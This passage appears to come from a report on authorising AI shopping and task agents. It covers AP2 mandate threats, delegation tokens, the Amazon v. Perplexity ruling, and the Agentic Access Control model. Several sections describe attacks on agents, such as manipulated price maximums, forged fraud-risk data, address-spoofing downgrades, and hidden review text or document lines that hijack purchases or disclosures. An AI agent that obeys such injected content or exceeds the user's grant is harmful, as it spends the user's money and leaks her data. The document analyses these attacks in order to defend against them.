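4. The trusted surface shows the user the $80 maximum and the missing restriction, described as headroom for the checkout. No warning appears, so she approves.

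The merchant then charges $80 for the camera. Every signature is valid and the price is within the signed limit.

The attack requires a careless prompt change and a user who approves a number above the one she asked for, and Aviv and colleagues do not measure how often it would work. But it shows that signatures protect the limits only after somebody has written them. The proposed fix is for the trusted surface to reject any maximum above the user's own limit. The surface must get that limit from a source the agent cannot alter, such as her original message, which is also where intent certificates start.

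Aviv and colleagues list 48 threats to AP2 v0.2 and rate eight of them as high in at least one configuration. The number rated high depends on a scoring formula that averages ordinary software severity with agent features such as autonomy. Poisoning the agent's information before signing scores 7.2, just above the threshold of 7.0. Eight outside experts scored a sample of the threats and reached the same severity band in 111 of 120 ratings. The method is therefore consistent, but that does not establish how likely an attack is.

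Some of the other attacks work without misleading a user. In one, a thief with a stolen card number runs a shopping agent and fills in the fraud-risk data that accompanies the Payment Mandate, entering a low risk score and claiming that the cardholder has passed an extra identity check. Google's sample software doesn't verify where that data came from. In another, an attacker advertises an address that differs from the official AP2 address by one character. An agent that compares addresses loosely falls back to v0.1 and loses the newer version's protection against reused mandates.

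Aviv and colleagues also wrote a scanner for these weaknesses. With all its methods switched on, it found 14 of the 18 they had planted across four set-ups. One it missed was poisoned information in a shopping agent made of several smaller agents, the kind of agent in the camera attack.

They found no complete public AP2 system to test, so all of these results come from their own system. They also summarise two earlier studies of v0.1. One used hostile product text to change an agent's rankings and leak user data without tampering with a mandate. The other found ways to reuse mandates or attach them to different purchases, which v0.2 partly addresses.

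### Passing authority to another agent

A mandate is a *delegation credential*, a record that lets one party act for another within limits. The most common kind is the OAuth token, which lists what one app may do in another on the user's behalf.

If an agent uses the user's token, a service cannot tell the two apart. OAuth's Token Exchange extension, published in 2020, avoids this by issuing a token that names both the user and the agent. A shop can then log that the agent acted for the user and apply different rules to the agent's requests. A newer OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets the token carry details such as an amount and a payee, which ordinary OAuth permissions cannot express. Both extensions work only if the service supports them.

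Agents often hand part of a job to other agents, and authority could grow at each handover. Surapani and colleagues hold that in a well-formed system authority can only stay the same or shrink as it passes down the chain, a rule called *attenuation*. The issuing server can enforce this rule each time an agent requests a new token. *Macaroons*, a kind of token that Google researchers introduced in 2014, enforce it without contacting the server again.

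A macaroon starts with an identifier and a code computed from a secret key K that only the issuer knows. Anyone holding the token can add a condition *c*, and each new code depends on the one before:

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier), sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ).

HMAC is a standard function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The holder passes on only the latest code. Suppose the buyer's agent has a macaroon for spending up to $200 and gives a second agent a copy with the added condition "only at this merchant". The second agent could add "only today", but it cannot remove the merchant condition, because it would need the earlier code. Adding "up to $500" would not raise the limit, since a purchase has to satisfy every condition. As with Progent's automatic updates, the set of permitted actions can only stay the same or shrink.

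Agentic Access Control proves a more general version of this rule in its formal model. Attenuation alone does not limit total spending, because two agents with copies of the same $200 token could spend $400 between them unless someone counts both purchases against the same limit.

AP2's open mandates also set conditions that the agent can satisfy but not change. But each mandate is tied to one agent's key, and v0.2 does not define how one shopping agent could pass a mandate to another.

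### Binding an approval to what the buyer saw

If the buyer approves the trainers at $199 and the merchant then adds $15 for shipping, the hash of the checkout record changes. The merchant has to compare the hash in the mandate with the hash of its latest record, so the buyer's approval is no longer valid and the agent has to ask her again. Codex similarly limits a user's approval to one retry of an exact action.

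For most online payments that a payer starts, EU rules already require the bank to show her the amount and the payee and to tie her authentication code to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. AP2 extends this idea to the items and the terms of sale. Approving a range of amounts fits the EU rules less easily, because the buyer may be away when the final amount is known.

A hash covers the record the buyer signed, which can differ from what the screen showed. In one AP2 example, the agent's request contains text for the confirmation screen and, separately, the mandates to sign, and both give $150. A compromised agent could put $150 in the text and $1,500 in the mandates, so the trusted surface has to compare them or build its display directly from the mandates. Aviv and colleagues list this mismatch as a threat and recommend signing only the exact content that the user saw.

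### When the buyer disputes the purchase

The law and the card networks' rules, not AP2, determine who pays for a mistaken purchase, and most of that law was written with human shoppers in mind. In a dispute, someone can check AP2's mandates and receipts against each other and use them as evidence.

In the United States, Regulation Z caps a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. Use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. Under the regulation's official commentary, a cardholder who lends her card to a relative or colleague is liable if that person exceeds her instructions, unless she has already told the card issuer that the person may no longer use the card. The same rule applies under the commentary on Regulation E, which covers debit cards and other electronic transfers.

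Both regulations define a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so it is uncertain how they apply to software. A bank could argue that the buyer used a tool, or that she gave her card to the company behind the agent. Either argument makes it hard for her to call the purchase unauthorised just because her agent chose badly.

For the trainers, the outcome would probably depend on what went wrong:

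- *The agent paid $199 for trainers she dislikes.* She authorised this kind of purchase, so she would have to rely on the merchant's returns policy. In the EU, she could usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason.
- *The agent paid $205.* A relative who overspends leaves the cardholder liable partly because the bank never knew the limit. Here the credential provider had the $200 limit in the mandate and should have refused, so she has a much better argument, at least against that provider.
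- *The merchant sent different trainers.* This is an ordinary dispute about delivery. Regulation Z lets her report a billing error within 60 days of the statement, and the signed checkout record would show what the merchant promised.
- *An attacker took over the agent.* She could argue that the attacker made the purchase and had no authority from her. The mandates might count against her, because they would show her own agent's valid signature.

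The EU's second Payment Services Directive, which the EU is replacing, gives the buyer a somewhat stronger position. A payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form she agreed with her bank. The bank has to refund an unauthorised payment, normally by the end of the next business day. A record that someone used her card is not necessarily enough to prove she authorised the payment. A signed mandate is better evidence, but a court could still ask whether she consented to this purchase.

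The directive also lets a payer ask for a refund within eight weeks if the payment went through the seller, she did not know the exact amount when she authorised it, and the amount was more than she could reasonably have expected. The user who asked for a $50 camera might dispute the $80 charge on these grounds. The bank could reply that she approved an $80 maximum, or that her agent later signed for the exact amount. The outcome may depend on whether the law treats the agent's signature as hers.

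That question also affects the sale itself. Under the US E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract is not invalid just because an "electronic agent" made it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. The Act does not specify when an agent's action is attributable to that person.

Evidence helps only if it reaches the bank that handles the complaint. Merchants, card issuers and networks do not routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for payment cards, has released a draft framework for payments by agents, partly to give these companies access to that information. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping standard that can carry AP2 mandates, uses them only when both the shop and the shopping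 platform support them, according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*. A shop may also refuse to deal with the buyer's agent, even if she has signed a mandate.

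## Amazon v. Perplexity: whether the user or the website authorises an agent

In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over its web browser, Comet. Comet could act as an agent, shopping in a customer's Amazon account with her permission but without Amazon's.

### How Comet shopped on Amazon

According to the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals' August 2026 opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.*, the Comet browser runs on the user's own computer and works much like Google Chrome. It adds an optional agent, the Assistant, that can browse a site and buy things for the user. Because the Assistant works inside the browser, it can use the accounts the user has logged in to.

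Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use its store. It repeated this after the Assistant started shopping there. The two companies mainly disagreed about disclosure. A browser sends each site a *user-agent string*, a short text that identifies the software making the request. Perplexity chose not to send a string showing that an agent was active, which would have let Amazon block the Assistant. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's allegation that Comet sent the same string as Chrome. Amazon identified and blocked the Assistant at one point, and the companies dispute whether Perplexity then knowingly altered the string.

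Amazon (2025) sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter on 31 October and sued four days later.

The appeal turned on how information moved between the user's computer, Amazon's servers and Perplexity's servers. Suppose the user asks the Assistant to find her some gold trainers:

1. *Load.* Comet requests a page from Amazon's server and displays it on her computer.
2. *Capture.* The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers. Her request and any relevant browsing history may go with it.
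3. *Instruct.* Perplexity's servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. *Act.* The Assistant follows them in the browser, for instance by opening a product page, and the browser sends Amazon the next request.

Perplexity's servers therefore never contact Amazon's directly. Amazon receives requests from the user's computer, under her login, even though the instructions came from Perplexity. The screenshots also carry information from her computer to Perplexity. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) notes that Amazon alleges Comet worsened data-security concerns by routing private account information to Perplexity.

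### "Access" and "without authorization"

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law from 1984, and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond what it was authorised to access, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Any computer used in interstate commerce counts as protected. The same wording defines a crime, so a broad reading in a civil case can also expose people to prosecution.

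In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court took *access* to mean entering a computer system or a part of it, such as a folder or database. Under the ruling, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains, someone with permission to use a computer exceeds authorised access by taking information from areas that are off limits to her, but not by using permitted information for an improper purpose. The rule resembles an operation-level check because it depends on which files she may open, not why she opens them.

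The phrase *without authorization* leaves open whose authorisation counts, a question that matters more for agents. Ropes & Gray cite an earlier Ninth Circuit ruling that copying data from public web pages is not access without authorisation. That ruling did little to help Perplexity, because customers' accounts are behind a password. A customer can share her password, but Amazon owns the computers.

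The same appeals court had dealt with this conflict in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a service that displayed a user's contacts from several social networks on one page. During a promotion, it had messages sent to users' friends inside Facebook, with the users' consent. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter, Power Ventures carried on, and the court held it liable. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises the rule as allowing a site to revoke a third party's access even if users voluntarily shared their login details. No court had applied this rule to AI agents before Amazon's case.

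If Perplexity was the one accessing Amazon, the rule seemed to decide the case. Amazon had objected both before and after Comet's release, so the users' consent would not have been enough.

### The March injunction

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She had indicated at the hearing it was a close call, but her short written order relied on "strong evidence" that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". She counted the many hours Amazon's staff had spent building tools to detect and block Comet as Amazon's loss.

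The order barred Perplexity from using agents in the protected parts of Amazon's systems and from creating or taking over accounts for that purpose, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. It also required Perplexity to destroy the data it had obtained. None of this took effect, because Chesney gave Perplexity a week to ask the appeals court to intervene, and that court suspended the order while it considered the appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

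### Why the appeals court treated the agent as a tool

Three judges heard the appeal in June. One of them, Eric Tung, suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy, according to a report of the hearing on Stockopedia. Perplexity's analogy was Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card details at checkout, though nobody would accuse Apple of entering Amazon's servers.

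The judges ruled for Perplexity on 4 August, in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith. He began with the word "whoever" in the CFAA, which covers people and organisations. The Assistant is neither, so it cannot "access" anything in the legal sense, however advanced it is. The court then considered whether Perplexity had used the Assistant to enter Amazon's computers, and concluded that it probably had not. The user entered them with the Assistant's help, and Perplexity did not enter them just by receiving her screenshots and sending back instructions.

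Smith also relied on the *rule of lenity*, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute against liability. If Perplexity were breaking into Amazon, its users could be guilty of helping, and he doubted that Congress meant to expose shoppers to prosecution for that. The California claim failed for the same reason, although California may define "access" more broadly.

Neither of the precedents that the two companies mainly relied on matched the facts closely:

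| Case | What the software did | Who accessed the site |
|---|---|---|
| *Power Ventures* (2016) | Caused messages to be sent inside Facebook | The court assumed it was the company |
| *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022) | Copied data that Facebook had already sent to the user's browser | Not the company |
| *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026) | Navigated Amazon from the user's browser, on instructions from Perplexity's servers | Probably the user |

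If the Assistant is a tool, it could be the user's or Perplexity's, because each directed part of what it did. The user gave it a goal, and Perplexity's servers gave it the steps. The court's answer depends heavily on the fact that the requests were sent from the user's computer.

The opinion also gives little reason for distinguishing *Power Ventures*. Smith wrote that the cases differ "in several respects", but he developed only one, that the earlier judges had assumed access without discussing it. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* offers a clearer reason. On the law firm's reading, Power Ventures' own systems sent messages to Facebook without going through a user's machine. This would explain the different results, though the opinion does not use those terms. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing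 Amazon*, welcomes the decision but notes that it leaves *Power Ventures* in place. A company that accesses a site itself can therefore still lose its authorisation when the site objects.

### From hacking law to contract law

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent* (2026) quotes Amazon's argument that the ruling had weakened site owners' power to set the terms on which agents "may enter their secure systems". The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

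On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity in it of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If that statement was about how Comet communicates, the accusation could matter a great deal, because the judges limited their ruling to the facts before them.

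Amazon had also started blocking Muse, a Meta assistant, the previous evening. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon said Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant cannot see passwords or payment methods, which it keeps in secure storage.

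Constantin says both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law. The block also did not need a court order, because Amazon's servers are an enforcement point where Amazon can refuse any agent it can recognise.

### The case for letting Amazon refuse

Amazon owns the computers that run its store. A customer can accept risks to her own money and data, but it is less clear that she can accept risks to the store on Amazon's behalf. If a hostile product page hijacked an agent in thousands of customers' accounts, Amazon would have to handle the cancelled orders, the complaints and possibly the fraud, and the customers' consent would give it no control over any of this.

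Amazon's request for disclosure is modest compared with a ban. A shop that knows an agent is acting can apply different limits to it or ask the customer to confirm an unusual order, which it cannot do if it sees only Chrome and a valid login. Amazon compares shopping agents to food-delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part.

The security worry has some basis. Amazon's letter cites press coverage of security audits in which Comet opened an obvious phishing email, visited the malicious site and asked the user for her banking details without a warning. But the evidence of danger to Amazon itself was weak. Only one of the risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and it was not Amazon. Perplexity said the expert could not fully reproduce the risks and that it had dealt with them. The appeals court accepted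 that the Assistant might introduce some security risk, but not enough to favour an injunction.

Amazon also argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price, delivery method or product. The judges found this harm too abstract, and questioned how much shoppers would blame the Assistant when they had chosen to use it. The argument is about protecting customers, who can stop using the Assistant if it shops badly. The blog Educated Guesswork similarly found that one of the main security points in Amazon's original complaint was about threats to the user.

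### The case for letting users choose their tools

Perplexity compares the Assistant to a person the customer has hired. In a statement quoted by CX Dive, it accused Amazon of not believing in "your right to hire labor, to have an assistant". The customer may already open her account, compare products and place orders. On this view, letting software do these things for her gives her no new access, so Amazon has no more reason to object than it would to a browser that fills in her address.

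Amazon also competes with Perplexity. It has its own shopping agent, Rufus, and launched agentic products in 2025. If it could use an anti-hacking law to exclude outside agents, its customers might have to choose between Amazon's agent and none. That agent would presumably serve Amazon, which earns more when customers buy more. The appeals court shared part of this concern and wrote that an injunction would "impair consumer choice".

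Others supported Perplexity because of how Amazon's reading could affect other software. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a joint brief with the American Civil Liberties Union, points out that journalists and researchers study online platforms with automated tools that often rely on volunteers' accounts. If a platform's objection were enough to make such tools illegal, the platform could stop research it disliked. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argued that Comet's users, not Perplexity, access Amazon. EFF notes that the judges adopted its description of the system.

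The analogy with a hired assistant has limits. A shop can ask a human assistant to leave, even if her employer sent her with a list and a credit card, and it would normally know, or could ask, whether she was there for someone else. Amazon's case for a right to refuse the visit is stronger than its case for enforcing that right with a hacking statute, and Perplexity's argument is likewise stronger against calling the visit a crime than against Amazon's right to refuse it. The August decision leaves room for both positions because it removed only the hacking claims, and only for now.

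### What the court left open

The judges were ruling on a preliminary injunction, so they estimated who was likely to win on the evidence so far. Their opinion binds federal trial courts in nine western states, but courts elsewhere can disagree with it. The judges also said they were not creating a legal regime for agents.

The judges did not decide whether Perplexity could control the Assistant in a way that would make the company, rather than the user, the one accessing Amazon's servers. Cooley warns that agents carry more legal risk when they run in a browser on the provider's computers, as many do, because those computers contact the site directly. The law might therefore treat either the shopper or the provider as the visitor depending on where the agent runs, even when the request and the purchase are the same. This gives developers a reason to route requests through users' computers,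 whether or not that is safer.

Location may not be the only test. In comments added to McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman expects courts to examine what a provider does to help its users. He cites a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against a company whose software helped brokers buy scarce tickets, partly by relaying their requests through many internet addresses. Goldman thinks a provider could cross an "undefined and currently invisible line" and become the responsible party. He expects this to make outcomes inconsistent and lawsuits expensive to defend.

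**Tort claims.** A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligence or interference with someone's property, that does not depend on a contract. The judges said they were not deciding whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for the Assistant's actions. A shop that could prove an agent had damaged or overloaded its systems might sue in tort, and it would not have to show that the word "whoever" covers the agent.

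In a footnote, the judges said that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with customers. Those terms most obviously bind the customer who accepted them. Amazon could refuse her agent, or perhaps close her account. Cooley expects agent developers to face contract claims too, but a site would first have to show that the developer was bound by its terms or legally responsible for the user's breach.

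If the user is the one who accesses Amazon, she may also be liable for doing so without authorisation. Goldman asks whether Amazon could bring hacking or other claims against users now that Perplexity has largely escaped them. The opinion has some internal tension, because the judges rejected Amazon's theory partly to protect users from criminal liability, but then held that the user is the one who accesses Amazon.

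She would have good defences. The judges doubted that Congress meant to make her a criminal for using Comet this way. She could also rely on *Van Buren*, because her account is open to her, and visiting it with a forbidden tool is arguably more like having a forbidden purpose than opening a forbidden file. But this argument is untested for agents, and it would not help her against a claim that she broke Amazon's terms.

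Goldman sees no easy way to settle the underlying conflict. If sites can turn any condition into a legal barrier, ordinary users may break rules they never read, but if sites cannot, even a refusal as clear as Amazon's has no legal force. Site owners need some power to keep out hostile visitors, but Goldman expects them to claim more than they need.

### Who chose the trainers?

Suppose a user asks the Assistant for one pair of gold trainers for no more than $200. The Assistant buys two pairs at $190 each, from a seller with a poor returns policy, and has them sent to her old address. Under the August ruling, she is the one who accessed Amazon. But she did not ask for a second pair, and she may never have seen the address on the order.

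The court had no reason to examine such choices. It needed to identify who entered the computer system, and one answer covered the whole visit. Whether she authorised what happened inside depends on each purchase and its details. The permission she needs from Amazon and the permission the agent needs from her can come apart in either direction:

| | Amazon allows the agent | Amazon forbids the agent |
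|---|---|---|
| **She authorised the purchase** | Nobody objects | Amazon objects, as it did to Comet |
| **She did not authorise the purchase** | She objects | Both object |

The second pair of trainers would still be a mistake even if Amazon allowed Comet on its site or Perplexity won every remaining claim. The purchase would be the user's only in the sense that the request came from her browser. Who has to pay for it is a separate question, governed by payment law and the card networks' rules.

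Perplexity blurred this difference when it told the court that the Assistant "has no 'intent' apart from what the user directs it to do". That may be right about legal responsibility, but it is a poor description of how an agent works. Amazon pointed out that Perplexity had itself described the Assistant as acting "like an efficient human shopper", and a human shopper makes choices.

If an attacker hijacked the Assistant with hidden text in a product review, telling it to order a gift card for a stranger, the order would be sent from the user's computer under her login. By the court's reasoning, she would probably still be the person who accessed Amazon, even though the attacker had chosen the purchase.

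Courts may face such choices under other laws. Shumaker, another law firm, notes that many statutes depend on what a person "knows", "intends" or "causes", and that judges may have to decide whose knowledge and intent an agent's actions reflect. Judge John Hinderaker asked at the June hearing whether an AI agent ever has intent. The panel could decide the appeal without answering that question because it found that Perplexity probably never entered Amazon's computers.

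Neither company alone has the evidence to answer the question for a particular order. Amazon has the order and the clicks that led to it, all under the customer's name. The customer's request and the instructions that followed it passed through Perplexity's servers. If the Assistant had identified itself in its user-agent string, Amazon would have known that software was doing the clicking, but not that the customer had asked for one pair.

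## Agentic Access Control: a formal model of authority over effects

To catch the second pair of trainers, Amazon would have needed a record of what the customer had authorised, which was one pair for no more than $200. In November 2026, Wei and Xiong proposed Agentic Access Control (AGAC), a formal model in which every task starts with such a record.

*Agentic Access Control* argues that an agent's authority should be a set of permitted effects for one task, instead of a list of permitted tools. Permission to use a mail tool doesn't limit which documents the agent sends or to whom. A supplier can also change what a tool does without changing its name, so the same list of tools can come to permit different effects.

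### Effects and grants

In AGAC, an effect has up to four parts:

e = (action, resource, recipients, amount).

Sending summary S to Alice is a *disclose* effect on S with Alice as the recipient. Paying $199 is a *spend* effect with an amount. A grant γ names who issued it, which agent holds it and for what task, and then sets four kinds of limit. For the report to Alice, these might be:

- *C*, the permitted effects: reading the approved records and disclosing S to Alice.
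- *O*, the obligations: a reviewer must approve S before it leaves the company.
- *X*, the context constraints: the company directory may supply Alice's address.
- *Δ*, the validity conditions: the grant lasts 24 hours and allows one further delegation.

A grant service issues the grant before the agent starts. Each grant has a version number, which goes up when someone changes or revokes it.

Wei and Xiong divide the model into five parts, which they call control planes:

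| Part | Question | In the report for Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | What may happen? | Reading the records and disclosing S to Alice |
| Plan | What would this plan cause? | The hosted plan would also disclose records to another company |
| Delegation | Who else acts, and with how much authority? | A reviewing agent may read S but not send it |
| Flow | Where may the data go? | S keeps the restrictions on the records behind it |
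| State | Is the authority still valid and unused? | Nobody has revoked the grant, and the message has not gone yet |

### The Permit test

Before a call runs, the system looks up its *effect contract*, a signed list of everything the call could cause. For a call *c*, the contract is κ(c). A plan π is a sequence of calls, and its estimated effects Ê(π) are all the effects in their contracts. The state σ records what agents have already reserved, spent or attempted. The test is

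Permit(π, γ, σ) ⟺
Ê(π) ⊆ C
∧ κ(c) ⊆ C for every call c in π
∧ all obligations in O discharged
∧ all data flows permitted by the labels λ
∧ reservation successful in σ.

The plan as a whole and each call in it may cause only permitted effects. Any required approvals must exist, the data may go only where its labels allow, and enough of any shared limit must remain. A call without a known contract fails.

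At any single moment, the first two conditions are equivalent, because Ê(π) combines the contracts of the individual calls. The system checks the first when the agent proposes a plan, to decide whether the work fits the grant. It checks the second before each call, in case the agent has since changed its plan or a supplier has changed a tool. Delegation has no separate condition because it changes which grant the test uses.

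The hosted plan fails because disclosing records to the analysis service is not in *C*. A message to Bob fails too, but the system can block it and still allow the message to Alice only if the mail service's contract distinguishes between recipients. If the contract specifies only that the tool can send anything to anyone, the system blocks both messages, and the user has to authorise all mail or send the summary herself.

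### Five theorems and what they assume

1. *Delegation cannot add authority.* A sub-grant γ′ is narrower than γ if C′ ⊆ C, O ⊆ O′, X ⊆ X′ and Δ′ implies Δ. It can remove effects and add conditions, but not the reverse. If every handover produces a narrower grant, and an enforcement point verifies each credential and applies the test, no agent in the chain can get permission for an effect outside the original *C*. Engineers must put the limits themselves in the credential, because a label such as "mail" gives the enforcement point nothing to compare.

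2. *Data cannot widen authority.* Whatever a document contains, the test permits only effects in *C*. This assumes that grants, contracts and credentials arrive with valid signatures, separately from anything the agent reads, and that every call goes through the test. "Also copy Bob" then fails even if nobody recognises it as an attack. Engineers must verify the signatures and close every route around the test. If the user has authorised sending to either Alice or Bob, a document can still steer the agent towards Bob.

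3. *Only permitted effects occur.* This holds if every contract is complete, so that Effects(c) ⊆ κ(c), and if every effect passes an enforcement point that applies the test. Engineers need accurate contracts even for outside services whose code they cannot read.

4. *Shared limits hold.* If a task has a budget B, committed spending never exceeds B, however many agents share the budget or retry. Engineers need a common ledger that checks and reserves in one indivisible step and refuses requests when it is unavailable. Outside services must recognise repeated requests or report what happened to them.

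5. *Restrictions survive a chain of checks.* Suppose a call passes one enforcement point that applies rules R₁ and another that applies τ(R₂), a translation of rules R₂. Writing ⟦R⟧ for the effects that rules R permit, the two together permit only effects in ⟦R₁⟧ ∩ ⟦τ(R₂)⟧. If the translation keeps data labels intact and ⟦τ(R₂)⟧ = ⟦R₂⟧, no restriction disappears. Engineers need message formats that carry the labels and rules.

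For the fifth theorem, Wei and Xiong propose adding four fields to each message: the data's label, a hash of the rules, the grant's version and a sequence number. These fields are missing from the two main agent protocols, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which passes tasks between agents.

The proofs are only a few lines long because the theorems follow almost directly from the assumptions. The first two theorems cover what the test permits, so a call with a false contract can pass and then do something the contract doesn't state. Only the third covers what actually happens. Its main assumption is that the contracts are true, which Wei and Xiong acknowledge they cannot guarantee.

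### How "send S to Alice" becomes "may send mail"

The user's policy specified a summary and a recipient, but the agent's credential only granted permission to send mail, so the assistant could copy Bob. Zhou and Zhang use a case like this to show how a restriction can be lost between components even when each follows its own rules.

Their condition for preserving it is

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧.

P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it. E(M(P)) is everything those controls allow. The function α restates these effects in the policy's own terms, for instance by turning an email address into "Alice" and a file number into "S". ⟦P⟧ is what the policy allows. For the mail credential:

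- ⟦P⟧ = {send S to Alice}
- α(E(M(P))) = {send S to Alice, send S to Bob, send the full report to Alice, …}

The second set is not contained in the first, so the condition fails as soon as the system issues the credential, even if the agent never writes to Bob. A tester could therefore find the fault before anything goes wrong. The condition protects the user's limits but does not ensure that the task gets done, since an implementation that blocked all mail would satisfy it.

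The company can fix the fault by checking the recipient and content, either at the mail service or before the request reaches it. Surapani and colleagues explain that a checkpoint at the mail service may detect a valid credential and an outside recipient but have no information about the user's task, so it has to allow all such messages or refuse them all. A checkpoint close to the model has more information about the task, but other software may be able to bypass it. They recommend using several checkpoints.

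They found a similar loss in Amazon's Bedrock platform, where one agent can call another. Every call goes through an access check, but the components pass on the credential without the task, and the second agent works under the permissions attached to a role rather than a narrower share of what the user delegated.

### When a tool's description is wrong

Zhou and Zhang suggested effect contracts as a way to check their condition, and AGAC makes them a basic part of the model. A contract lists what an operation may read, what it may send and to whom, and what it may change elsewhere. The system may block useful work if the contract lists an effect the tool cannot produce, or allow something nobody authorised if the contract omits one it can produce.

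Suppose the assistant follows the local plan for Alice's report and uses a tool described as converting local PDF files into text. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a tool like this that uploads the file to an outside service. If the tool's contract repeated the description, the call would pass the Permit test and still make the disclosure that the user rejected the hosted plan to avoid.

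One study used a language model to compare descriptions with code for 19,200 tools on 2,214 MCP servers. The model flagged 9.93% of the tools as inconsistent, and 35% of the servers had at least one such tool. In a hand-checked sample, 96% of the flags were correct. In about a quarter of the inconsistent tools, the main problem was an undeclared side effect, such as changing a system setting or sending data out. More often, the description listed something the tool could not do, which wastes the agent's time but discloses no information.

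These were informal descriptions written to help models choose tools, and signed contracts might be more accurate. But Wei and Xiong expect contracts for outside services to come from developers' statements, code analysis and observed behaviour, and developers' statements can be wrong in the same way. Earlier work mostly assumed that contracts already existed, so *Contract2Tool* (2026) tries to learn from observable evidence what tools require and produce.

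A correct description can also go out of date. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that developers had changed or withdrawn 54.6% of the original tools in its sample by the latest versions. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry that had published more than one version. Of these, 40.6% had changed what they advertised without changing any identifier, and 4.2% had moved to a different host under the same name. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so a company can't use it to find out whether a tool does something new.

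AGAC ties each contract to a version of the service. If the service reports a new version, the old contract stops working, and the service's operator or an authorised auditor must sign a new one. This is a sensible default, but a remote service can change its behaviour without reporting a new version.

A sandbox offers some protection that does not depend on the contract. If the PDF converter has no network access, it cannot upload the records, regardless of its description. Blocking network access does not work for tools that need it, such as mail.

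### Two agents and one purchase

Suppose the user wants one pair of trainers, and her agent lets two other agents each buy one pair from a different shop. Each can stay within its own limits while the two together exceed hers, as with two copies of a $200 token, so the first theorem does not rule this out.

A shared counter is not enough if an agent can read it and update it in separate steps:

| Step | Check, then update | One indivisible step |
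|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent A finds one purchase left | Agent A checks and reserves the purchase |
| 2 | Agent B finds one purchase left | Agent B tries to reserve and fails |
| 3 | Both record a purchase and buy | Only agent A buys |

In AGAC's ledger, a new reservation of amount *a* succeeds only if

reserved + committed + a ≤ B.

Here the limit is B = 1. After A's reservation, B's request would bring the total to 2, so the ledger rejects it. When A's purchase goes through, the ledger moves it from *reserved* to *committed* and the total stays at 1.

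An attacker can still get around the limit by splitting a goal across tasks, just as they could by splitting refunds. For example, they might create eleven $5 tasks when the user has only $50 to spend. Wei and Xiong therefore add a running budget for each user, which blocks the eleventh task.

The agents also have to be able to reach the ledger. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proves that agents cut off from each other can safely keep spending only if each already holds an exclusive share of the budget. A single purchase cannot be split, so one of the two agents would have to wait.

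### Retries

If agent A sends its order and gets no reply, the shop may or may not have received it. The obvious response is to release the reservation after a timeout, but Zhu and Wang show how this can cause overspending. In their example, a user authorises two purchases, one for each of two agents:

1. Agent B makes its purchase.
2. Agent A sends an order, but the reply gets lost.
3. The controlling software assumes A has failed and gives its allowance to B.
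4. B buys a second item, and then A's original order goes through.

The agents have now made three purchases under a grant for two. Zhu and Wang therefore keep counting an uncertain purchase against the budget until the system has reliable evidence of what happened, and AGAC does the same. But one lost message can then block the user's only permitted purchase indefinitely.

Agents could check whether the order exists before trying again. Li (2026) tested this in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, using nine models and simulated services over 25,930 runs. When an action had succeeded and only the reply was missing, the strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of runs. When the first request was still in transit, they found nothing and duplicated it in 56%. Li proves that an agent relying only on such checks, however capable, cannot guarantee both finishing the task and avoiding duplicates unless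 it knows how long a request can remain in transit.

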